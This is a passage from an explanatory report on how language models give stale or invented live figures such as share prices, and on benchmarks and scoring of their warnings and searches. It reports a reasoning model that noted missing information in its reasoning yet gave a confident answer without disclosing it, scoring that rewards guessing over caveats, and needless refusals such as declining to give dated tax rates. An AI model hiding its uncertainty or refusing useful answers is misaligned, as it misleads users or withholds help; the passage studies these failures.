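| Llama 2, with sample answers | $489.30 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, question only | $6,380.50 | 2.7% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, with sample answers | $234.50 | 3.4% | 0% |

An average error of $6,380 over 560 questions adds up to about $3.6 million. A single absurd answer, or a few questions about one very expensive stock, could account for nearly all of that total, so the averages are a poor guide to the usual error. The models rarely got the whole-dollar part of a price right, which is better evidence that they had not memorized these prices.

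The sample answers in the published prompt all give prices for one company, between $8.81 and $12.13. They contain almost no information about the other shares, but including them reduced the average error by more than 90 percent while barely changing how often the models got the dollars right. They probably showed the models what sort of number to write. This is some evidence that a model can fill in a price from a general idea of what share prices look like, though a few extreme answers could again have a large effect on the comparison.

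Kang and Liu also tried DoLa, a method that compares a model's layers to bring out facts stored in its weights, but it didn't produce any exact prices. A data tool worked much better. They described a price-lookup function to the models and asked them to write the call for it. After seeing one example, all four models got every valid call right, meaning they requested the right share, day and type of price. Kang and Liu did not check whether the models then reported the returned price correctly.

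### Could a model blend several prices?

Suppose a model learned from its training documents that Tencent traded at $41.26 and at $52.88. It generates a price in pieces, often one to three digits at a time. If it produces "52" for the dollars and "26" for the cents, the result is $52.26, which appears in neither record. It might also tend to produce numbers that lie among many of the prices it learned. The midpoint of these two is $47.07, close to the invented $47.10 in the earlier example.

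Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, found imprecise recall in four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They asked the models about 1,300 past events that people had bet on through the website Polymarket. A model could correctly recall that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but date the ceremony September 22 instead of September 15. Such an error could come from blending the dates of several ceremonies or from simply guessing, and the study was not designed to distinguish between these causes.

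Researchers could test this more directly by training a small model on documents that give a few share prices for a fictional company, then asking it for the price many times without giving a date. If the model mostly recalls prices, its answers should match those in the documents. If it blends them, many answers should fall between the documented prices or combine the dollars of one with the cents of another.

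### How far a share price or exchange rate drifts

When a model does recall an old price, its likely error depends on how old the price is and how much the share moves. *Volatility* is the standard deviation of a price's percentage changes, usually stated for one year. Suppose the daily changes have standard deviation d and each day's change is independent of the others. Their variances then add up, so the standard deviation after n days is d × √n. With annual volatility s and a price that is t years old, this becomes

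typical deviation ≈ s × √t.

A share with 30 percent annual volatility will typically have moved about 30% × √1.5 = 37 percent after 18 months. A currency pair with 8 percent volatility will typically have moved about 10 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other ages.

| Age of the remembered value | Share with 30% volatility | Currency pair with 8% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 9% | 2% |
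| Six months | 21% | 6% |
| 18 months | 37% | 10% |
| Three years | 52% | 14% |

Because the typical error grows with the square root of the price's age, it grows fastest at first. A six-month-old share price already has more than half the typical error of an 18-month-old one. Age is counted from the date of the price the model gives, not from the training cutoff, so a lower row of the table applies to a model that defaults to an older price.

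"Typical" here means one standard deviation. About a third of prices will have moved further, and half will have moved less than about two thirds as far. The range is also lopsided for large moves, because percentage changes compound. If the old price was $100, the price 18 months later has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between $69 and $144.

The formula assumes that prices have no trend, that changes are independent and that volatility is constant. Ignoring a trend makes little difference over 18 months, because a share that gains 8 percent a year on average would rise about 12 percent, while the typical deviation is 37 percent. The other assumptions can fail badly. Volatility rises in a crisis, and a government can hold an exchange rate almost steady for years and then abandon it overnight.

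Share splits cause errors unrelated to volatility. When Nvidia split its shares ten for one in June 2024, each share became worth about a tenth as much, although the company's value didn't change. A model that gave a price from before the split would be wrong by a factor of about ten even if the market had not moved. Currencies have no equivalent of an ordinary share split, which is another reason a remembered exchange rate is usually a better guess than a remembered share price.

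### Weather, scores and news

Unlike prices, temperatures keep returning to a seasonal pattern. The average for the time of year is therefore a reasonable guess at today's temperature in Madrid, and a better one than last year's reading for the same date. Travel guides and climate tables repeat these averages, so a model without live data will probably give something close to them. If a city's daily highs typically differ from the monthly average by four degrees, the model's answer will usually be wrong by about that much, whether its training ended last month or three years ago.

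A model can only guess the temperature from the seasonal average if it has the place and the time of year. Without a date, it might describe a summer day in winter. The average also fails when the weather matters most, because it doesn't reflect today's storm or heat wave. A plausible temperature could make the rest of an invented forecast more convincing.

A model has no earlier score to repeat for a match in progress. It may recall the result of a previous match between the same teams, or it can write a common score. Suppose the home side in a soccer match averages 1.5 goals, the visitors average 1.2, and goals occur independently at a steady rate. The most likely final score is then 1–1, and a model that always gave that answer would be right about 12 percent of the time. The next most likely score is 1–0, with a probability of 10 percent.

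An invented soccer score will sometimes be correct by chance, which may make the model seem better informed than it is. An invented basketball score will almost never be correct, because each team often scores more than 100 points. For a match still being played, the model would also have to guess how much time has passed. It could even give a score for a match that has not started.

A model can also invent news, which is usually more than a single number, by continuing the stories in its training data. If those stories describe a planned summit, the model may report that it took place, as GPT-4o may have done with the meeting between Biden and Xi. These guesses are right when events go to plan, but they can't include a surprise resignation or an earthquake. An answer built from old stories will therefore tend to make the present look too much like the recent past.

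Bhaskara and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this point. They compared the models' forecasts with how well the models recalled the ten most similar past events. Forecasts were worst when the model had recalled the wrong outcome for those events. Recalling nothing was also associated with worse forecasts, but the estimated effect was a third as large. Recalling past events incorrectly may therefore harm forecasts more than not recalling them at all. The study can't establish the cause, because both recall and forecasting may depend on how much training text there is about a subject.

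These explanations for weather, live scores and news are inferences from how the quantities behave and what training documents contain. The evidence on prices is better, but the experiments above mainly covered shares, indexes and economic statistics, so the explanation for exchange rates also relies partly on analogy.

### CRAG and the speed of change

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests whether outside information helps models answer questions, and sorts its 4,409 questions by how quickly their answers change.

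| Speed | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time (changes over seconds) | Costco's share price today | 437 (10%) |
| Fast-changing (no more than daily) | When the Lakers play tonight | 564 (13%) |
| Slow-changing (no more than yearly) | Who won the Grammy last year | 1,007 (23%) |
| Static | A person's date of birth | 2,401 (54%) |

The researchers saved up to 50 web pages for each question and built simulated data services, including one for share prices. For fast-changing and real-time questions, they collected this material when they wrote the question, so that the correct answer would stay the same in later tests. In each prompt, they gave the time of the question and told the model to write "I don't know" if it was unsure. Human reviewers had instructions to mark an answer about a significantly different period as incorrect, so a stale price would be marked wrong.

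*Retrieval* means fetching outside information and adding it to the prompt. The table gives the two best models' results on all question types, with the fullest version of retrieval.

| Model | Retrieval | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | No | 32% | 29% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 34% | 14% | 53% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 44% | 30% | 26% |

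With retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo answered ten more questions per hundred correctly, but also about 17 more incorrectly. Yang and colleagues attribute the additional wrong answers to irrelevant material in the search results. The model had often declined to answer without search results, and the extra pages apparently made it more likely to answer.

With retrieval, the models scored much lower on real-time and fast-changing questions than on slower ones, where the score was the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For models without retrieval, the researchers cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 correctly answered fewer than 15 percent of slow- or fast-changing questions. A model without retrieval could give a correct real-time price only by luck, or if the price had hardly moved since its training.

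Finance supplied 434 of CRAG's 437 real-time questions, so the real-time result may reflect the difficulty of financial questions as well as how quickly the answers change. CRAG has no weather category, and none of its sports questions are real-time.

Yang and colleagues also tested five products that searched for information themselves, including the 2024 versions of ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Copilot Pro. These products answered 53 to 63 percent of the questions perfectly and 16 to 25 percent incorrectly. Questions about real-time and fast-changing information were still among the hardest.

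These scores are now a historical baseline, although *DynaRAG* (2026) still cites the 34 and 44 percent figures to show the limits of simple retrieval. In *Stream RAG*, Arora, Khan and colleagues (2025) turned CRAG questions into speech and tested small models that listen and reply aloud. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 11 to 26 percent with search and data tools, and to 34 percent after extra training in using them. This confirms that tools help, but results from a small speech model are a poor guide to how well the best text models of 2026 perform.

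Repeating CRAG with a current model would also be less informative, because the questions are from 2024 or earlier and the prompt gives their dates. A newer model's training data may include Costco's price on the day in question, so the model could answer a "real-time" question by recalling that price. A fair test of live figures needs new questions about dates after the model's training cutoff.

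### Why cents and timestamps mislead

Kang and Liu asked Llama 2 Chat for the highest price of the stock with the ticker CC on May 23, 2022, and it answered $149.99. The prompt contained no price data, but the answer has the same form as one from a price service. Shop prices often end in ".99", so the model may have drawn on the general pattern of dollar amounts, though this is only a guess.

People usually have to look up or measure something to give an exact figure. Someone who half remembers a share price will say "about fifty dollars", while someone reading it from a screen may say "$52.88", so a listener can reasonably take the cents as a sign that the speaker checked. A language model can write cents without checking anything, because share prices in its training documents usually include them. Giving more digits than the available information supports is called *false precision*.

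For an 18-month-old share price with a typical deviation of 37 percent, even the first digit may be wrong today, and the cents contain no useful information about the current price. Readers also can't reliably use the cents to tell a recalled figure from an invented one, because GPT-4o could reproduce some old index levels exactly.

A timestamp can be even more misleading. Financial websites commonly print the date and time beside a price, and a model can reproduce this format. If the system prompt contains today's date, the model can attach it to an old price. A user who checks the date and finds it correct may then trust the price more. Rounding the price to "about $50" would remove the false precision, but the user could still take it for today's price unless the answer also included how old the figure was.

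## Why the answer often carries no warning

Rounding a price doesn't help much if the reply leaves out how old the price is. To give a proper warning, a model has to detect that the answer changes with time, compare the age of its information with the likely date of the question, and include the result in its reply.

Any of these steps can fail on its own. When Llama 3.1 judged a level of lead in workers' blood by outdated limits, it probably failed at the first step, because nothing in the question sounded like a request for current information. A model that treats its cutoff date as today's date fails at the second step, and one that misjudges its own cutoff may fail there too. A model can also complete both steps and still leave out the warning.

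A model can give a basic warning about a share price or a live score just by recognizing the type of question, with little need to compare dates. Comparing dates matters more for facts that change every year or so, such as tax rates, because the model's information may still be correct.

### FreshQA and answers that expire

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that later tests of outdated answers have reused. It sorts questions by how long their answers last. Answers in the fast-changing group, such as the title of Brad Pitt's most recent film, typically change within a year. The researchers left out questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week, to keep the answer key up to date, so FreshQA doesn't cover share prices or temperatures.

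In an April 2023 test without web access, GPT-4 declined to answer 60 percent of questions with fast-changing answers, while ChatGPT declined only 16 percent. Both OpenAI models had access to the current date and had a stated cutoff of September 2021, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained them to respond rather than from the information they had about recent events.

Vu and colleagues gave credit only for confident, definite answers or replies from which the right answer was obvious, so GPT-4 scored no better for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. Under the stricter of their two marking schemes, an answer that began "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021" earned credit only if the fact had evidently not changed since. On questions about events since 2022, GPT-4 scored lower under this scheme than Flan-PaLM and Codex, which gave short answers without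 caveats.

This marking makes sense for a test of whether people get the current answer. But a developer who used the score as a target would have a reason to train a model to leave out caveats.

### How often models warn

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models give warnings when they should. The Meta researchers collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, along with others that it should. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. One of the six question categories, "stale", covers events after a model's pre-training. Others include questions with false premises and questions that leave out necessary details.

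Some of the benchmark's stale questions come from FreshQA. The researchers compared FreshQA's answer keys from October 28 and December 18, 2024. A model was supposed to abstain if the answer had changed between those dates and to answer otherwise. This rule misses many questions that a model can't answer reliably. Suppose the answer to a question changed in spring 2024 and stayed the same for the rest of the year. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, so it would not contain the new answer, but the benchmark would still count a warning on that question as a mistake.

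A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human reviewers on 88 percent of a test sample. Under its instructions, a reply to a question about changing facts counted as an abstention if it either said that the model lacked current information or gave an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the cutoff, regardless of accuracy. A reply that gave Tencent's share price as about $47 and added that this might be out of date would therefore count as an abstention, even if the model had invented the $47.

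The judge's prompt also included the label for whether the model should have abstained, with a note that the label might be wrong. Including the label may have biased the judge's verdicts toward it.

The main measure is *recall*, the share of questions a model should decline to answer that it does decline. Llama 3.1 8B's recall was 95 percent for stale questions, its best result in any category, compared with 79 percent for questions with no known answer and 53 percent for those with false premises.

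This suggests that even a small model from 2024 usually gave some warning when a question was clearly about current events. The figure calls for caution because the model was judging its own answers here. On a smaller version of the benchmark, with up to 100 questions from each dataset, recall for stale questions was only 74 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues also write that leading models struggle in every category except questions with unknown answers, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 95 percent.

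Two published replies show that models differ in whether they warn the user. When asked for the current audience score of a television series, Qwen 2.5 32B replied that its last update was in September 2023 and recommended checking the Rotten Tomatoes website. The small open model OLMo 7B was asked for the most recent president anywhere to run for re-election and lose. It gave no warning and named "President Hillary Clinton", who supposedly lost the office to Donald Trump in 2016.

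These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In Phan and Nguyen's Vietnamese test, most of the 2026 models that had information about the reform gave no hint of it when answering the plain questions, though Claude Fable 5.1 usually did. The requested answer was only a name, which left little room for a warning, so the other models might do better in ordinary conversation.

### Fewer warnings after reasoning training

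Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models were worse at noticing missing information than the models their developers had built them from. The table gives averages across the benchmark.

| Model | Correct answers where an answer was possible | Abstained when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
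| s1.1, made from it | 80% | 43% |

The reasoning models answered slightly more questions correctly but abstained less, by 24 percentage points on average. Most of the datasets have nothing to do with time, so the drop in abstention on stale questions could be larger or smaller. On FreshQA, models that did better on the answerable questions tended to abstain less on those whose answers had changed.

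One transcript shows how a model can leave a warning out of its final answer. The researchers removed the background from a math problem about a sliding ladder, which left s1.1 without the ladder's length or speed. The model wrote several times in its reasoning that the length was missing. It tried lengths of five and six meters, then worked backwards from the multiple-choice options. Its final answer was option B, with no mention of the missing information. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the reasoning as well as the final answers.

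A model asked for a share price might write in its reasoning that it has no access to live market data, then give a price without including that warning in its answer. If the app hides the reasoning, the user never sees the warning.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers too strongly. They looked for evidence in Tülu 3, a model family whose developers published a version after each training stage. Training on preferences between alternative answers raised average recall by ten points in both sizes tested. The next stage, which rewards answers that software can check, lowered it by only one or two points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 66 percent, about the same as ordinary models. Reasoning therefore does not always cause losses as large as those in the table.

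These findings are consistent with the Vietnamese test, in which reasoning made models much better at using a date in the question. That test required models to select a new fact already in their weights, whereas a stale question requires a model to indicate that it lacks the answer.

A system prompt can restore some of the warnings. The researchers used one to tell models that they had no internet access, that their knowledge ended in December 2023, and that they should reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient. This raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. Like Anthropic's prompt for Claude Haiku 3, theirs also included an instruction to answer as if talking to someone from "the above date", but it gave no such date, so models can evidently warn more often without being given today's date.

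### Why guessing can score better than silence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to guess. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who is unsure should always guess. Developers choose and adjust models partly by their scores on such tests, so training favors models that guess when they are unsure.

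Suppose a model's guess at a share price has a 2 percent chance of being right. Under the usual scoring, it earns 0.02 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know". If a wrong answer costs one point, the average becomes

0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96,

and silence is much better. In general, if a guess has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs c points, the expected score is p − c × (1 − p). This is positive only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a cost of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure, and with a cost of three points, only above 75 percent. Even a cost of 0.03 points would be enough to discourage the 2 percent guess.

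Whether a remembered figure is worth giving also depends on its age and on how accurate it has to be. Suppose a test accepts any figure within 5 percent of the true one. The table uses the typical volatilities given earlier, 30 percent a year for a share and 8 percent for a currency pair.

| Remembered figure | Chance of being within 5% | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 1 |
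|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, one month old | 97% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Share price, one month old | 44% | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| Exchange rate, 18 months old | 39% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Share price, 18 months old | 11% | 0.11 | −0.78 |

A model should give all four figures if there is no penalty, but only the recent exchange rate if there is one. To single out that figure, it needs a reasonable estimate of how old its information is.

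The CRAG results show how much scoring can matter. Without retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B look almost equal if only correct answers count. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers gives GPT-4 Turbo a score of 20 and Llama a score of only 3. Retrieval raised GPT-4 Turbo's share of correct answers but lowered this score to 14.

Kalai and colleagues do not think adding more tests for hallucination will solve the problem, because most prominent tests would still reward guessing. They want to change how those tests are scored instead.

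They also explain why pre-training produces guesses in the first place. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false, using a mixture that is half true and half false. They prove that, approximately,

share of false statements a model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it would sort wrongly.

A language model can produce false figures even if its training documents contain no errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, nothing in a statement shows whether it is true. According to "Why Language Models Hallucinate," if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model can be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Today's share price doesn't appear in that data at all, so a model that could only guess it would nearly always be wrong.

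### What the scoring argument leaves out

The argument works best for invented figures. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong. Such varied answers suggest that the model was guessing.

Penalizing wrong answers may not prevent stale ones. A model may assign 90 percent probability to the name of a former chief executive. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, then by the model's own estimate, answering will earn an average of 0.8 points, so the penalty gives it no reason to withhold the name. The model first has to recognize that someone else may now hold the job, and a change in scoring doesn't teach that directly.

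Checking for consistency may not help either. Some methods ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a sign of guessing. This would catch DeepSeek's three birthdays, but a model that recalls $52.88 every time would pass. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the general point that wrong answers don't always come from random guessing, so consistent errors can escape such checks.

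The proof about pre-training also treats each statement as permanently true or false. A sentence giving Tencent's price as $52.88 was true when someone wrote it and false a week later. Kalai and colleagues mention another common definition of hallucination, a statement with no basis in the training data. A stale price isn't a hallucination by that definition, because the training data contains it.

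Tests with fixed answer keys can reward outdated answers. If a test from 2024 asks who runs a company and nobody updates the key, a model in 2026 gets the point for naming the person who ran it in 2024. FreshQA avoids this through regular updates. The incentive is less direct for share prices, since most tests leave out questions whose answers change daily. A model would have to learn to guess on other questions and carry that over to prices.

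The argument also doesn't explain why warnings vary by type of question and by model. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on nearly all stale questions but only about half of those with false premises, and GPT-4 declined fast-changing questions almost four times as often as ChatGPT. All these models faced similar tests. A likely reason is that developers included different numbers of training examples with a warning that the model lacks current information, but they rarely publish enough of the data for anyone to check.

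### Do warnings drive users away?

Developers might also hesitate to add warnings because users dislike them. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some data on this from the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university, with 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. The study sorted the messages into 42 types. About 7 percent of the coded messages were "stated limitations", a type that includes replies in which ChatGPT said it had no real-time information.

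The researchers tested whether the types of messages in one week predicted how much a student used ChatGPT the next. With the other types held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in stated limitations predicted about 12 fewer messages from the student the following week. The same increase in wrong or inconsistent answers predicted about nine fewer. In this sample, admitting a limitation was associated with at least as large a drop in use as making a mistake.

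This correlation could arise in several ways even if the warnings put no one off. A student writing about current events will see many such warnings, then finish the assignment and need ChatGPT less. Busy weeks also produce more messages of every kind, and quieter weeks tend to follow. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy assignment period could affect the results.

The category is also much broader than missing live data. It includes refusals to help with illegal activity and replies in which ChatGPT said it couldn't run code or had no personal experiences. One student left after ChatGPT said it couldn't see two pages of a coloring book, which is weak evidence of how someone would react to a dated share price.

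In a second analysis, by contrast, students who saw more stated limitations kept using ChatGPT for longer before their last recorded message, with a hazard ratio of 0.03 (a value below 1 means a lower rate of stopping). This estimate is also unreliable, because the model had 23 variables for only 36 students, and a student's record ended when they donated it, even if they kept using ChatGPT afterwards.

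An experiment could settle the question by giving some users a figure with a warning and others the same figure without one. It would need to track more than return visits, because a user who checks a price website after seeing the warning may send fewer messages and still be better off. Users given an invented price may also return happily until they discover the error.

### Needless warnings and useful ones

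Warnings can also be unhelpful. A model's training cutoff is irrelevant to a question about the boiling point of water, for example. A disclaimer under every answer doesn't help readers tell which answers may be out of date, and they will probably learn to skip it. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students soon knew when to expect such replies and roughly how ChatGPT would word them.

A refusal can withhold useful information. In one of the students' conversations, ChatGPT replied that it had no real-time information on current tax rates in Canada. Tax rates usually last at least a year, so the rates from its training data, labeled with their year, would have been a good starting point. GPT-4's refusals in FreshQA may also have withheld useful answers, since answers in the fast-changing group can last for months.

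There is less evidence on how often this happens. Kirichenko and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, and found it was close to 100 percent on most datasets. One exception was the smaller Tülu model, where post-training lowered precision on stale questions. The labels may explain part of that drop, because the benchmark counts an abstention as inappropriate if the answer changed after the model's cutoff but before October 2024.

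A model without search should answer according to how quickly the fact changes and how well an old value indicates the current one.

| Question | A helpful answer from the weights |
|---|---|
| Boiling point of water at sea level | 100°C, with no warning |
| Tax rates | The latest rates the model has, with their year |
| Exchange rate | A rounded rate, with its month and year |
| Share price | An old price with its date, and a warning that it may be far off |
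| Score in a match under way | No score, and a statement that the model can't see live results |

A generic warning, that the model has no real-time data and the user should check elsewhere, is true and prevents the worst misunderstanding, but it doesn't indicate how wrong the figure might be. A useful warning gives the figure's date. The user can then tell that a month-old exchange rate is good enough for planning a holiday budget and that a three-year-old share price should be ignored. AbstentionBench counts outright refusals and both kinds of warning as abstention, so its scores don't show how often models give the date.

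When a model writes "as of my last update", it attaches its cutoff date to whatever price it produces. Models often recall values from well before their cutoff, so the phrase can make a three-year-old price look much newer. An invented price has no date at all. A model should give a specific date only if it recalls the date along with the price. Otherwise it is better to say that the price is from some time before the cutoff, or to leave the price out.

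## When the model could have looked it up

A model with a search tool doesn't need to work out the date of a remembered price, because it can look up the current price. Yet assistants with working search tools still present old figures as current. Getting the right figure takes several steps, and the model can pick up an old one at any of them.

### Five steps to a dated figure

Suppose someone asks an assistant with web search for Tencent's share price on October 7, 2026.

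| What the model has to do | How an old figure can get through |
|---|---|
| Recognize that the answer changes | It treats the price as an ordinary fact and gives $52.88 from its weights |
| Call the search tool | It recognizes the need for a search but answers without one |
| Write a query for the right date | It searches for "Tencent share price 2025" and finds last year's articles |
| Check the date of each result | It copies a price from a page that nobody has updated since spring |
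| Report the price with its date | It gives yesterday's closing price as the price "now" |

After either of the first two errors, the figure comes from the weights, just as it would without a search tool. The other three errors are harder for the user to notice, because the assistant did search and can show a source.

A model that has the wrong year can also mistake old search results for current ones. If it treats 2025 as the current year, it will write a query for 2025, and the dates on the old results will match.

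### Recognizing the need for a tool

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) separately measures two abilities, recognizing that a task needs a tool and actually calling the tool. The researchers gave 18 models 1,076 tasks, each with a list of tools. In the first test, the model only marked each tool as necessary or unnecessary. In the second, it carried out the task and could call the tools freely. Of the tasks, 310 needed outside tools for every part, 398 needed none, and 368 were mixed. The researchers counted a tool as outside for any of six reasons, including real-time data, private data and actions such as sending an email.

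For each task, the score is

(tools both needed and chosen) / (tools needed, chosen or both).

If a task needs a share price and an exchange rate and the model calls only the price tool, it scores 0.5. If a task needs no tools and the model chooses none, it scores 1. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Model | Marking, tools needed | Calling, tools needed | Marking, no tools needed |
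|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 94% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 81% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 84% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 98% | 96% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 98% | 97% | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 99% | 57% | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99% | 56% | 41% |

Every model did well in the first column, but a model could score 100 percent there by marking every tool as necessary, because those tasks apparently listed only tools they required. The last column suggests that some models nearly did this. Qwen3 without reasoning marked at least one tool as necessary on 92 percent of the tasks that needed none, so its 99 percent in the first column is weak evidence that it recognizes when it needs a tool. GPT-5 did well on both kinds of task and evidently could tell them apart.

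On 21 percent of the tasks that needed tools throughout, GPT-5 marked the right set of tools but then did not call that set. Nearly all the models' tool-calling errors on these tasks were failures to call a needed tool. Reasoning almost eliminated the problem for Qwen3, but DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, had one of the lowest scores.

A live figure may be easier to miss when it is only part of a request. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone asks for the capital of France and today's weather there, and the model should answer the first part from its weights and call a weather service for the second. On mixed tasks like this, GPT-5 lost 37 percentage points by failing to call tools it needed, compared with 19 on tasks that needed tools throughout. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model, lost only three points this way on mixed tasks.

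A model that omitted a call may have declined to answer rather than given an old or invented figure. Li and colleagues did not report separate results for real-time data, so the share of omitted calls may differ for prices or weather.

Li and colleagues always supplied the necessary tools, so their results don't cover cases where one is missing. The tests by Ross and colleagues are more informative about those cases, because models without any tools often tried to call one anyway. When Li and colleagues added ten irrelevant tools to the list, models chose or used the wrong tool more often. For a live figure, the wrong tool could be one that returns historical prices, and the model would then report a real price from a data service, but for the wrong day.

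### How often four assistants search

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers searching in ordinary use, with 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The users had requested copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them. ChatGPT and Grok each searched the web before about 6 percent of their replies, DeepSeek before 5 percent and Claude before 3 percent.

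These rates are low partly because most messages don't need a search, and partly because the ChatGPT records go back to 2023. The rates rose over time on all four platforms, and reasoning models searched more than others. The assistants searched most often on topics where answers tend to change, such as weather, travel, shopping and events, and least often on programming, mathematics and language. These topic averages don't show how many people asked for today's temperature and got an answer without a search.

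People use the four assistants for different things, so the researchers also sent the same 1,000 opening messages to one model from each company through its API. They took the messages from the ChatGPT conversations, choosing 500 that had led to a search and 500 that had not. A language model then rated the factual accuracy of each reply from 1 to 5. For messages that had led to a search, the researchers repeated the request with search turned off.

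| Model | Messages with a search | Accuracy with search | Same messages, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3. Averages elsewhere in the paper imply that about 129 messages led all four models to search, which is nearly all of the 140 that led GPT-5.3 to search. So there seems to be a core of messages that trigger a search in every model, while the models differ on the rest. A question about a share price probably belongs to that core, though the study did not test this.

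Search improved accuracy for every model except Claude, which searched most. Answers that a model gave without searching got even higher ratings, between 3.85 and 4.42. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need a search. The result fits that conclusion, but the messages answered without a search may just have been easier.

The ratings are a rough guide. On a sample of 30 replies, three people agreed about factual accuracy hardly more than chance would predict (a weighted kappa of 0.005). The rating model was told to consider whether information was up to date, but the paper doesn't mention giving it web access for this task. Without that access, it could easily have accepted a plausible old price.

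### Written rules for searching

A developer can tell a model in its system prompt when to search. Amani and colleagues compared the rules for three OpenAI models, using a third party's published copies of the prompts, so the wording may differ from OpenAI's. They also reorganized the rules under common headings. The first heading covers information that changes often, such as news, weather, prices and sports. It is identical for all three models, so the researchers probably wrote it themselves.

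When the user asks, GPT-5.3 Chat must search to check anything that could change over time. The rules for o4-mini require a search whenever the model is even slightly unsure that its knowledge is current, and include the instruction "Err on the side of over-browsing". Both rules cover a share price.

GPT-4.1 mini has a weaker rule, under which it should search whenever it would otherwise refuse to answer because its knowledge might be out of date. This helps when the model would have declined to give a price, but it helps less when the model would have confidently given an old one, because no refusal triggers the search. Other rules for the same model do mention the weather and the date of a team's next game.

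To see how much the rules matter, the researchers gave each model the rules of the others and sent the 1,000 messages again.

| Model | With GPT-5.3 rules | With GPT-4.1 mini rules | With o4-mini rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

The rules made some difference, especially for o4-mini, which searched in response to about a quarter fewer messages when it had the GPT-5.3 rules. But the choice of model mattered more. Even with instructions to search too much rather than too little, GPT-5.3 searched in response to only 169 messages. A developer can't assume that a model will look up prices just because the system prompt tells it to. It would be safer for the software to get live figures from the data service itself and put them in the model's input.

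### Searches that can't find an answer

Searching for every question would prevent many stale answers, but it has drawbacks. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied *over-searching*, or searching when it can't improve the answer. They wrote or collected 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because they asked about a future event (such as who won the 2030 World Cup), had a false premise, or left out a necessary detail. Nine models answered the questions both without search and with up to ten searches per question.

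Search raised the share of answerable questions that the models answered correctly from 56 to 69 percent. But with search, they abstained on 48 percent of unanswerable questions, down from 55 percent without it. CRAG had shown a similar trade-off when retrieved pages led GPT-4 Turbo to give more right answers and more wrong ones.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, had a large effect on the average for abstention. It abstained on 61 percent of unanswerable questions without search and 28 percent with it. The average for the other eight models fell from 53 to 50 percent. So for most of them, search helped much more on answerable questions than it hurt on unanswerable ones.

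The same problem could arise with live figures if someone asks for tomorrow's exchange rate or the score in a match that hasn't started. The search will return forecasts, previews and earlier results, and the model may pick a number from them. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained more when the retrieved text stated that the answer was unknown. A page that gives the match's starting time might also make the model more likely to abstain.

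A question about today's share price is answerable, so the study gives little reason to skip the search. OpenAI's o4-mini gained most from its first search, and its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven. A price lookup should rarely need that many. The study also tested web search, but the results above come from models searching its default source, a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. That copy is a poor source of live figures, so these results are better evidence about abstention than about prices.

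Developers also have a financial reason to limit searching. Xie and colleagues estimate the cost of a question as

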